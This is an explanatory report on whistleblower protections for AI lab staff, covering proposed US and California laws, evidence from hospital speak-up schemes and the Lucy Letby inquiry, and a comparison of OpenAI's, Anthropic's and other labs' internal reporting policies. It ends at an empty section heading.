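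Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. That somewhat overstates the burden, because the employee would only need a reasonable belief. But the wording may give the earliest warnings the weakest protection. If the researcher is the first to notice what H3 can do, Halden has not yet failed to respond to anything when the researcher first talks to the manager.

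The bill would also give double back pay to an employee who wins, but Gitau and colleagues warn that the law on unvested shares is unsettled. The Halden researcher from earlier still has $2 million unvested after two years. If the researcher earns $400,000 a year and wins after a year out of work, double back pay comes to $800,000 before interest, well short of the value of the lost shares. The researcher would also be entitled to return to the job, and the shares might then resume vesting, but not everyone would want to go back. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the bill explicitly name shares, protect the visa status of foreign staff, and cover outside evaluators who test a lab's models.

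### Should the law protect reports of lawful danger?

Supporters say that employees see new dangers before lawmakers do. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups argue that earlier insiders often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Bullock and Arnold give the example of a lab that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards, misdescribes its test results and launches anyway. They doubt that an employee who told the government would have had any legal recourse.

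SB 53 has since made some misleading statements illegal, so a Californian employee might now be able to report the false test results under it. The danger would still be hard to report, because the damage in Bullock and Arnold's example is tens of millions of dollars, below the law's billion-dollar threshold. In cases like this, protection can depend heavily on whether the company also lied about the risk it took.

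Federal law already protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger and railway workers who report hazardous conditions, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*. They were commenting on a draft that seemed to protect reports of lawful risks only if the company had broken its own policies, and they objected that this would give companies a reason to write weak policies. SB 53 has a mild form of the same problem, because staff have fewer breaches to report if their lab promises less in its framework.

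Objections to the idea concern vague standards and trade secrets, although Bullock and Arnold had seen little open opposition to the bill in mid-2025. Neither a company nor its staff can easily tell in advance which complaints about a launch will count as reports of a "substantial" danger. Supporters answer that courts have interpreted the phrase for decades, but those cases involved government employees and can offer little guidance on the danger from a model that nobody has built yet.

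The word "specific" keeps the standard from covering every disagreement about strategy. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms would probably remain unprotected. Coxon's complaint that labs are racing towards catastrophe might therefore fail even under the bill. Congress could drop the word, but then almost any employee who disliked a launch could claim protection, and managers might hesitate to discipline employees for reasons unrelated to safety.

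The concern about trade secrets is strongest when an employee goes public. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a lab obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff, and that publishing a model's dangerous abilities might help attackers. A confidential report to an official carries much less of either risk. These risks are a good reason to treat disclosures to journalists differently from reports to regulators, but they hardly justify leaving reports to regulators unprotected.

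Gitau and colleagues would protect people who go public if other routes had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. This is close to the European rule. Without such protection, an American researcher has no protected way to tell the public if the attorney general ignores their report.

### Has anyone at a lab used these laws?

At least one former lab employee has sued. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, filed a case in a California court in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says he repeatedly pressed for safety measures on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rejected them. Kim says he was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety in September 2025, but Ba fired him just before it. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately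 respond to requests for comment.

The suit accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he probably can't rely on its protection for reports of dangers that break no law. His complaint says that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. The wording seems meant to present a worry about danger as a report of lawbreaking, which section 1102.5 requires. A court's decision on this argument will matter to other lab staff with similar worries. If Kim's account is right, he spoke up internally well before the public heard from him.

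Retaliation is hard to prove in other disputes too. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. The insiders who complained to the SEC in 2024 used securities law to challenge OpenAI's agreements rather than a model launch.

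No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section seems to have become public. Employees may have used the section quietly, since the law exempts their reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary won't include concerns that staff raised only inside a lab.

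## What did speak-up schemes in hospitals achieve?

Hospitals have tried for about two decades to get staff to raise concerns, with modest results. Training leaves doctors and nurses feeling more able to speak up, but it doesn't reliably change what they do, and there is little evidence that it protects patients. England also gave every hospital an employee whose job is to receive concerns. Staff have used the scheme heavily, but researchers can't say whether it has made people more willing to speak up. Senior doctors spoke up about the nurse Lucy Letby, but the hospital took about ten more months to call the police.

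### How like an AI lab is a hospital?

In most workplace research, employees speak up to help the organisation, but hospital staff mostly do it to protect patients, as Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) point out in their research review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*. In this respect, hospital staff resemble a worried AI lab researcher more than the restaurant managers and credit union staff in other studies do. A mistake in a hospital can also kill someone, and a junior doctor's career depends heavily on the seniors whose decisions they might question.

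Power in a hospital doesn't always follow rank. Okuyama and colleagues describe junior doctors who depend on help from experienced nurses and found it hard to refuse the nurses' requests even when they strongly disagreed. At a lab, a new team leader might be just as reluctant to contradict the engineer who understands the training code.

Hospitals resemble AI labs less in the kinds of concerns staff raise. Okuyama and colleagues looked at staff who notice a colleague's mistake or risky act, such as a missed diagnosis or a broken rule, and left out whistleblowing to the public or the authorities. A nurse who sees a surgeon reach for the wrong instrument may prevent harm by pointing it out, but a researcher who thinks the company should not train its next model has no similar moment to step in. The hospital evidence therefore applies much better to concerns about a failed safety test than to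 objections to the race between labs.

### Does training make people speak up?

Many courses teach staff a set wording for raising concerns. One popular version, the two-challenge rule, comes from aviation. A person who gets no proper answer to a concern raises it again, and then takes it to someone else. Trainees often practise on actors or mannequins in a simulated emergency.

Okuyama and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of 2012 and found 26, of which 19 were American. Five tested some kind of training. In two, junior doctors spoke up more afterwards. In the other three, more participants said they felt able to speak up, though one presented very little data. Asking people how confident they feel at the end of a course is much easier than finding out what they do six months later when a consultant is in a hurry.

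A randomised trial gave a less encouraging result. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, then watched them in a simulated operation where a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. The workshop made no statistically significant difference. The anaesthetists said they had held back because they were unsure there was a problem, respected the other person's experience or feared the reaction. The trial was small and could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

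The senior person's behaviour seems to matter more. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist at a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students, chosen at random, to speak up and discouraged the rest, then later made a deliberate mistake. Twenty-three of the 28 encouraged students spoke up (82 percent), compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30 percent). None of the students had taken a course in assertiveness. They were beginners working with a stranger, so the effect may be smaller for doctors who have worked with the same surgeon for years.

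Both results fit a criticism made by Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) in *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’*. They reviewed 34 papers on attempts to get health workers to speak up and found the research piecemeal. Few researchers had built on earlier studies, and many had repeated their flaws. Researchers had also consistently overlooked how hierarchy and working relationships can cancel out the benefits of a well-designed course. For example, a nurse who has learned how to phrase a concern may still stay silent on a ward where the consultant snaps at questions.

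### Does speaking up protect patients?

There is little doubt that speaking up can prevent harm. In one study reviewed by Okuyama and colleagues, about three quarters of junior and senior doctors remembered a junior speaking up to prevent harm to a patient. Three other studies found that communication errors arose partly because juniors or nurses hesitated to tell a senior doctor something.

In another study, of anaesthetic teams in a simulator, how much the nurses spoke up predicted 18 percent of the variation in the teams' technical performance. Okuyama and colleagues print a p-value of 0.17, which would mean that chance could easily explain the result, but this looks like a misprint, since 18 percent across the 31 teams in the original study gives a p-value of about 0.017. The direction of the effect is uncertain, since being a better team may also lead its members to talk more.

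The best evidence on deaths comes from American hospitals for military veterans. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. During the study, the annual death rate after surgery fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and by 7 percent in the others. But the programme introduced briefings before operations, debriefings afterwards and checklists as well as teaching staff to challenge one another, and hospitals were not chosen for it at random. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from people speaking up.

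| What researchers measured | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rose after training in three studies | People rated themselves |
| Speaking up | Rose among junior doctors in two studies; no significant change in Raemer and colleagues' trial | Small numbers, and often a simulator |
| Deaths after surgery | Fell faster in trained hospitals | Training came with checklists and briefings |

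A culture in which everyone watches for mistakes might even make staff less careful about their own work, because they rely on colleagues to catch their errors. One study in the review suggested this, but it included only a handful of people from each specialty, so the evidence is tentative. A lab with several layers of safety testing could have the same problem if each team assumes that the next one will catch any errors.

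### Counting concerns that nobody raised

Researchers can't observe silence directly, so they have to ask about it. Schwappach and Niederhauser's *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (2019) surveyed 817 staff at Swiss psychiatric hospitals. Staff answered three sets of questions about the past four weeks: how often they had a specific concern about a patient's safety, how often they raised one, and how often they kept one to themselves.

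The three sets are useful because each number is hard to interpret without the others. A nurse who raised nothing in four weeks may have seen nothing wrong or may have hidden five concerns. Asking about speaking up and silence separately also fits Sherf and colleagues' finding that the two are only weakly related. The four-week limit makes recall more reliable than in older studies, where interviewees had to think back over their whole careers.

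The method still misses dangers that people don't recognise. Okuyama and colleagues cite a study in which doctors rated the potential harm in common clinical situations lower than nurses did. A doctor who sees no danger will truthfully report having withheld nothing. People who distrust the hospital may also skip the survey or doubt that it is anonymous. An AI lab would still learn more about its hidden concerns from a few questions of this kind than from any count of hotline calls, because people who stay silent don't call the hotline.

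### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's scheme grew out of a scandal at Stafford Hospital, where patients suffered appalling neglect in the late 2000s. The hospital was run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, one of the local organisations that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). The lawyer Robert Francis led a public inquiry into the hospital and then a wider review, published in 2015, of how the NHS treats staff who raise concerns. His work suggested that people kept quiet both because they feared repercussions and because they felt speaking up was futile (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2018, *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*).

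From October 2016, every NHS trust in England had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Staff can go to the guardian about poor care, unsafe buildings, a colleague's behaviour or anything else that troubles them. The guardian listens, takes the concern to a manager who can deal with it, follows up and reports back. Guardians don't usually investigate cases and can't order anyone to fix a problem. A new body, the National Guardian's Office, trained and supported the guardians and collected their figures.

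Guardians work for the trust, which gives them access to managers that an outsider would lack, but staff may question their independence. Guardians' rank also causes problems. One guardian told the researchers that some staff considered them "too senior to approach", but that more junior guardians struggled to get answers from managers, according to a summary by NIHR Evidence, a service of England's main public funder of health research.

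### What the researchers found

Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians by telephone. They then spent three months in each of six trusts, four running general hospitals and two mental health services. There they held 109 interviews with executives, board members, union representatives and workers who had used the scheme, and watched guardians and their meetings for about 240 hours. One of the researchers sat on an advisory group for the National Guardian's Office, but the findings are not favourable to the scheme.

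Policymakers had said guardians could make a major contribution to the NHS, but most trusts then spent as little on them as they could. Some worked full-time, while others fitted the role around another job. Jones and colleagues found that the role varied so much that they call "guardian" an umbrella term for several different jobs.

Many guardians said they had too little time to respond to concerns properly, and none left to look for patterns across cases or encourage people who had never come forward. "I'm just being reactive", one said. The work was also distressing. Guardians spent their days hearing from frightened or angry colleagues, often without psychological support, and some doubted they could carry on.

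Trusts had badly underestimated how many people would complain about bullying and harassment. Safety concerns were rarer than guardians had expected. One guardian said they came in "not as much as I should or as often as you would think". Later national figures are consistent with this. In the year to March 2024, fewer than a fifth of the cases that guardians recorded had any element of patient safety.

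That doesn't necessarily mean staff were hiding dangers. Hospitals have other routes for reporting clinical mistakes, including incident forms and the doctor in charge, whereas someone with a bullying manager may have nowhere else to go. Bullying can also be a safety problem, because nurses are less likely to question a surgeon who humiliates people. Still, the pattern does show that a general-purpose channel receives mostly workplace complaints. A lab that opened one to catch warnings about its models should probably expect most messages to be about managers, pay and promotions, and would need enough staff to find the few about models.

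The trusts that used their guardians best had curious leaders, who looked for problems, examined what staff had reported and compared it with other information. For instance, a director who saw three bullying complaints from one ward might look up that ward's medication errors. Where leaders were less curious, the guardian could deal with each complaint without anyone asking what the complaints had in common. But well-run trusts may have more curious leaders and also be better at everything else, and six cases are too few to tell whether curiosity itself made the difference.

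Jones and colleagues set out to learn which versions of the guardian role worked best, but concluded that trusts varied too much to compare fairly. It is also almost impossible to tell whether having a guardian helped at all, because the government required every trust to appoint one at about the same time, which left no group without one. If half of the trusts had started two years later, researchers could have compared the two halves, much as Neily and colleagues did with surgical training.

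### Can an organisation appoint its way out of fear?

Senior NHS staff doubted from the start that guardians would be enough. In 2017 and early 2018, Martin and colleagues interviewed 51 people, mostly trust leaders but also eight guardians. They found that leaders could appoint a guardian and rewrite a policy without much difficulty, but changing what employees believed about speaking up was far harder. In some teams, people still remembered a colleague's disciplinary case years later. Nationally, stories of whistleblowers who could not find work again undid some of the reassurance.

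The government may have made things worse by introducing a legal duty for hospitals to tell patients about serious mistakes and apologise in writing, or face possible prosecution. Some interviewees thought the threat of prosecution frightened people and made openness look like a way of assigning blame. SB 53 also puts legal pressure on AI labs to report certain incidents, and could have a similar effect on staff who fear they caused one.

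The measures that leaders thought had worked were less formal. At one trust, executives toured the wards with a small budget and bought equipment that staff said was missing. Another chief executive ran an internal blog where staff could post criticism without anyone screening it first. A small equipment budget can counter the belief that speaking up is futile, because employees see within days that a complaint changed something. But the executives were describing their own efforts, and a nurse on the same ward might remember the visit differently.

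In a later paper, *Uncovering, Creating or Constructing Problems?* (2021), Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods found that guardians mainly helped people with unclear, lower-level worries. A nurse may feel that something is wrong on a ward without being able to point to a broken rule. Talking to a guardian could help turn that feeling into a concern that a manager could investigate. This may be the scheme's most useful contribution, because it helps people who would otherwise wait for solid evidence, although it was not quite what the government intended after Mid Staffordshire.

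### Are more reports a good sign?

Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in the year to March 2018 and about 32,000 in the year to March 2024. Supporters of the scheme can read the increase as growing trust in it, and critics can read it as a sign that the NHS is in worse shape, because the count alone is consistent with both explanations.

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. If a hospital receives 20 reports one year and 40 the next, it could have had more problems, staff could have reported a larger share of them, or both.

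| | Problems | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year: staff trust the hospital more | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year: care gets worse | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year: care improves and trust rises sharply | 100 | 40% | 40 |

In the second year, the hospital could have half as many problems as before or twice as many. A fall in reported concerns is just as ambiguous, and perhaps more dangerous because managers are tempted to welcome it. One NHS leader told Martin and colleagues about a small community hospital that had few complaints and attracted no attention, but its care of older people turned out to be poor and nobody had been speaking up.

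The national rise also has mundane explanations, since more organisations appointed guardians over the period and more employees learned that guardians existed. Guardians also had some freedom in deciding what to record as a case, which is why Jones and colleagues wanted a standard national system. They advised against judging a trust by its number of concerns alone. If a board rewarded managers for low counts, the counts would fall even if nothing improved.

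A count of reports can't be interpreted without a separate measure of either the problems or staff's willingness to report them. Deaths and infections can measure the problems, because hospitals record them whether or not anybody complains. The NHS Staff Survey, which hundreds of thousands of employees answer each year, is a rough measure of willingness. In both 2021 and 2024, about 62 percent said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. Cases recorded by guardians rose by more than half between the year to March 2022 and the year to March 2024.

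The increase in cases therefore probably didn't come from a general rise in trust. The survey could have missed a change among the small minority who go to guardians, since 32,000 cases is only about one for every 50 NHS employees. It also suggests that after several years of guardians, more than a third of staff still didn't say they felt safe.

Only about half of the respondents in 2024 were confident that their organisation would address a concern they raised. At least 12 percent of staff must therefore have felt safe to speak up without being confident that their organisation would act. The findings of Sherf and colleagues suggest that better protection would do little to make these people speak up more often, because they already feel protected.

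### The end of the national office

The government decided in 2025 to abolish the National Guardian's Office. BBC News' *Hundreds of NHS agencies to be scrapped* reported that it was one of 201 bodies ministers planned to scrap. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said the NHS needed "more doers and fewer checkers". A review of patient safety by Penny Dash had recommended handing the office's responsibilities to the organisations that provide care.

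NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) set the closure of the National Guardian's Office for the end of June 2026. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, took on some of the office's work from July, and the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, is to check that local arrangements work. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract still requires the role in 2026/27, according to the office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025). The office's last annual report, *Every Voice Counts* (2026), put the number of guardians at more than 1,500 in May 2026.

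The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts warned the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Their concern is reasonable, because a nurse with a complaint about NHS England may not want it overseeing the scheme. However, the old office had never been very powerful. It told the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, that it lacked the resources and powers to audit how trusts used its planning tool.

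The change also affects guardians' working conditions. Jones and colleagues had listed psychological support as part of the minimum every guardian needs. A national counselling service for guardians ends on 31 December 2026, after which employers must arrange counselling themselves, according to NHS England's guidance. Most of these employers spent very little on the role when they could decide how much to spend.

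### When doctors spoke up about Lucy Letby

Lucy Letby was a nurse in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and trying to kill seven others. She maintains that she is innocent, dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence against her, and the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice is reviewing the case. The Thirlwall Inquiry, led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, examined how the hospital had responded to the deaths and to the suspicions about her, but did not re-examine her guilt. It published its report in September 2026.

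| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | The first of the deaths; eight babies died that year, after a maximum of three in any year from 2010 to 2014 |
| May 2016 | People at a hospital meeting discussed possible incompetence or deliberate harm, and decided to wait and see |
| July 2016 | Consultants, the most senior doctors, took their concerns to executives, and the hospital moved Letby to office work |
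| May 2017 | The hospital asked the police to investigate |
| July 2018 | Police arrested Letby |

Most of these dates come from Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*, a news report on the inquiry's findings.

AsiaOne's *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026) says that staff sometimes failed to raise concerns or pass their suspicions on to managers. But Yvette Cooper, the health secretary, told Parliament that doctors had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on, and that organisations and individuals had repeatedly failed to act on it (Department of Health and Social Care, *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry*, 2026). Both failures happened in the same unit, and a scheme that made people speak sooner would have dealt only with the failure to raise concerns.

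The consultants had nearly every advantage that researchers who study silence would recommend. They were senior, there were several of them, they agreed with one another, and they had access to the people at the top. The hospital also had a policy for such situations, Speak Out Safely, which has its own chapter in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*. Guardians became compulsory only in October 2016, after the consultants had already gone to the executives. It is hard to see what a guardian would have added, since they would have taken the concern to the same executives.

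Executives commissioned a series of reviews instead of calling the police. The hospital upheld Letby's formal complaint about how it had treated her, and in early 2017 the consultants signed a letter of apology to her. This showed colleagues what happens to people who raise concerns. The former chief executive, Tony Chambers, denied obstructing a police investigation, but Thirlwall found that this was "precisely what he had done" for a year.

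*The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) reports that the inquiry concluded the chief executive, medical director and nursing director had acted to protect the hospital's reputation. They may also have thought they were protecting a nurse from an unproven accusation. The two motives would have been hard to tell apart from outside, and the consultants could not prove their suspicion.

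Hospital staff should start safeguarding procedures, which are steps for protecting patients from abuse, when they suspect a colleague of deliberate harm. This "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt", Thirlwall wrote, in a passage quoted by Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*. Many people believe an employee needs solid data before raising a problem, and the people who heard the concerns likewise wanted solid data before they would act.

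That criticism holds even if Letby is innocent. The hospital had an unexplained run of deaths and a serious suspicion about a member of staff, and an early police investigation could have cleared her or caught her. But the finding that quicker action would have saved some babies depends on her having harmed them. Hits Radio reports that after she left the unit there was no further death until September 2019. However, the hospital also downgraded the unit in July 2016, so it would normally have treated fewer of the sickest babies, and her lawyer disputes that the deaths stopped.

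One of the inquiry's 17 recommendations is a one-page protocol, due by the end of March 2027, listing what to do when someone suspects that a health worker has deliberately harmed a patient. Unlike most speak-up schemes, it puts the obligation on the person who hears the concern. Before anyone has a particular launch to defend, an AI lab could write a similar page for a failed safety test, stating who must pause the launch and whom they must inform. A page for an employee who thinks the company's strategy is reckless would be much harder to write, since nobody could agree in advance on what should trigger it.

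The board was the consultants' last resort inside the hospital, and it sided with the executives. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, criticises the inquiry for being too lenient on the directors. The directors discussed the deaths several times, and at a special meeting in July 2016 they appear to have accepted the executives' plans. One part-time director objected that Letby might be a danger to patients even under supervision, and raised this with the nursing director. The others supported the chair. Part-time directors typically work three or four days a month, seldom have medical training and rely on the executives for information, so they hear complaints about the executives together with the executives' reply.

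Outside bodies did no better. The Care Quality Commission inspected the hospital in February 2016 and, according to Cooper, failed to consider the data or ask the right questions. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, a professional body for children's doctors, reviewed the unit later that year at the hospital's request. The inquiry found that the College should have known from the outset that the matter should go to the police.

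## How do AI labs' internal reporting channels compare?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only big AI labs that have published rules for how staff can report a safety concern, and Anthropic has published only some of its. Both let staff report anonymously, and neither offers an appeal. The published channels look fairly good for an employee who has found a rule violation, but much weaker for one who thinks the company's strategy is dangerous. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described parts of their systems but have not published the policies behind them.

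### OpenAI's separate rules for misconduct and danger

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could take a concern to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Transformer saw a conflict of interest because the lawyers who handled the reports would also have to defend the company. OpenAI expanded the policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a compliance team runs the hotline and oversees the reports, and the company handles misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" differently.

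When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of the company's AI policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks the investigators for conflicts of interest and normally updates that person within 30 days. After some kinds of complaint, including those about retaliation, it may contact the person again about a month later to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting.

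Employees can raise a safety concern about anything that might harm customers or society, including gaps in testing or a new risk from a model's abilities, without alleging a breach. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can go to compliance or the hotline at any time. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. Its purpose is to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If compliance concludes that they did, it can close the case.

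The difference between misconduct and a safety concern could matter even when a lab breaks a promise. Suppose Halden, the invented lab, copies OpenAI's policy and then launches H3 with its biological-weapons test half done. If somebody skipped the rest of the test on purpose, that is misconduct, and the employee who reports it should hear back within 30 days. If the launch team misread the schedule, Halden could treat the same launch as a safety concern and take as long as it liked to respond. The employee could argue that SB 53 makes the breach illegal and therefore misconduct either way, but Halden would decide how to classify the report.

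OpenAI's staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. However, OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct and expects staff to report them, so OpenAI's own hotline takes both safety concerns and tips about colleagues who talk to the press. This is normal for a corporate hotline, but it may discourage an employee who has already spoken to a reporter from calling. OpenAI states that it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous caller.

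### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public at the time. Staff can report anonymously through third-party software from NAVEX, and outside research partners seem to be able to use the channel too.

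Reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. The officer is an odd choice of recipient because the role includes approving decisions to train or release models, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes. An employee who thinks a launch broke the rules may therefore be complaining to the person who approved it.

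Reports about the conduct of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer go to the company's president. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that employees would have a way to take such reports to at least one member of the board. A president can also be a director, so this may satisfy the promise, but the employee is still reporting one member of management to another.

Anthropic does better on what people may say in public. Of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic promised in its framework not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It has also committed to monitoring and reviewing how its reporting policy works. It once gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, some information about use of the channel, but it has not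 committed to regularly publishing figures on that use.

### What the other labs disclose

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent AI companies a questionnaire about their reporting channels. The table combines the companies' answers, which appear in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), with their published policies.

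| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct only | No |
| Who receives reports | Managers, compliance, legal or HR; compliance may involve a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Directors, an ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Managers, legal or HR |
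| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no technical safeguards specified |
| Deadline for feedback | 30 days for misconduct, none for safety concerns | None published | 90 days for a final outcome | None |
| Former staff | Can use some channels | Can use all channels | Can use some channels | Not protected, as of July 2025 |

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's answers with its policy, and the comparison shows that such answers can be generous. The questionnaire asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or other outside parties when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most favourable answer, "Full", but added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose "Full", but people outside Google can't check whether its internal policies have a similar qualification.

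xAI's answers changed a great deal in four months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that staff could not report anonymously and that management had to approve any investigation. By November it accepted anonymous reports, and its investigators no longer needed approval. But in July xAI had also said that its policy covered safety concerns that broke no rule, and in November it ticked only breaches of law. The company may have rewritten the policy, or a different person may have filled in the form.

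Meta did not answer the 2025 questionnaire. According to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public can't obtain, though the company has a hotline and a public ban on retaliation. OpenAI expanded its policy soon after Anthropic published its own, and Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that other AI companies might feel pressure to follow. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have followed.

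### How outside groups score the channels

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, scores each company's whistleblowing arrangements out of 10.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
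| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. OpenAI's 6 for investigations includes full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, but OpenAI sets deadlines for these only in misconduct cases. The Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports about AI risk to regulators and outside safety bodies, which seems harsh because the policy protects staff who report a potential catastrophe to the attorney general.

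Google told the Institute in 2025 that it acknowledged reports within seven days and reached an outcome within 90. In the 2026 index, Google scored 0 and 2 out of 10 on roughly those points. Either Google's answers changed or the scorers found little evidence to support them.

The Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The memoirist Sarah Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches hers.

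Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, including whether the framework encourages staff to speak up. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75 percent, OpenAI 25 percent, and most of the rest 10 percent or less.

xAI scores well above OpenAI on this measure, whereas the Institute ranked OpenAI higher. The rankings seem to differ mainly because Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks. They marked OpenAI down because its framework had no promise against retaliation, although OpenAI makes that promise in its Raising Concerns Policy. A company could apparently raise its score by copying such a promise from its policy into its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do.

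### The campaign to publish the policies

Since July 2025 AIWI has run a campaign called "Publish Your Policies", which has more than 35 signatories. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks labs to publish at least their whistleblowing policies, and then results such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people left after reporting. None of the labs publishes such results, but in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

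AIWI also sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. But AIWI still found no way to appeal, little detail on the compliance team's independence, and no sign that an employee could enforce OpenAI's promises in court beyond what the law already requires. That last gap is serious because American tech companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason.

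AIWI has a stake in this comparison because it helps AI whistleblowers and lobbies for stronger protections. It also held talks with OpenAI about the policy it then assessed. It discloses the talks and adds that OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings showed why self-policing is dangerous. AIWI also drew on the Future of Life Institute's data, so the two groups' agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings. But anyone can read OpenAI's policy and confirm that it offers no appeal.

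AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It notes that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers to the US financial regulator in 2021 had reported internally first, while 95 percent of the retaliation cases the regulator documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same 100 people and 20 of them suffered retaliation, it would have affected 19 of the 75 who reported internally (25 percent) and one of the 25 who went straight to the regulator (4 percent).

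That would make internal reporting about six times as risky. But the two figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some gap is also inevitable, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

### What lab staff say about the channels

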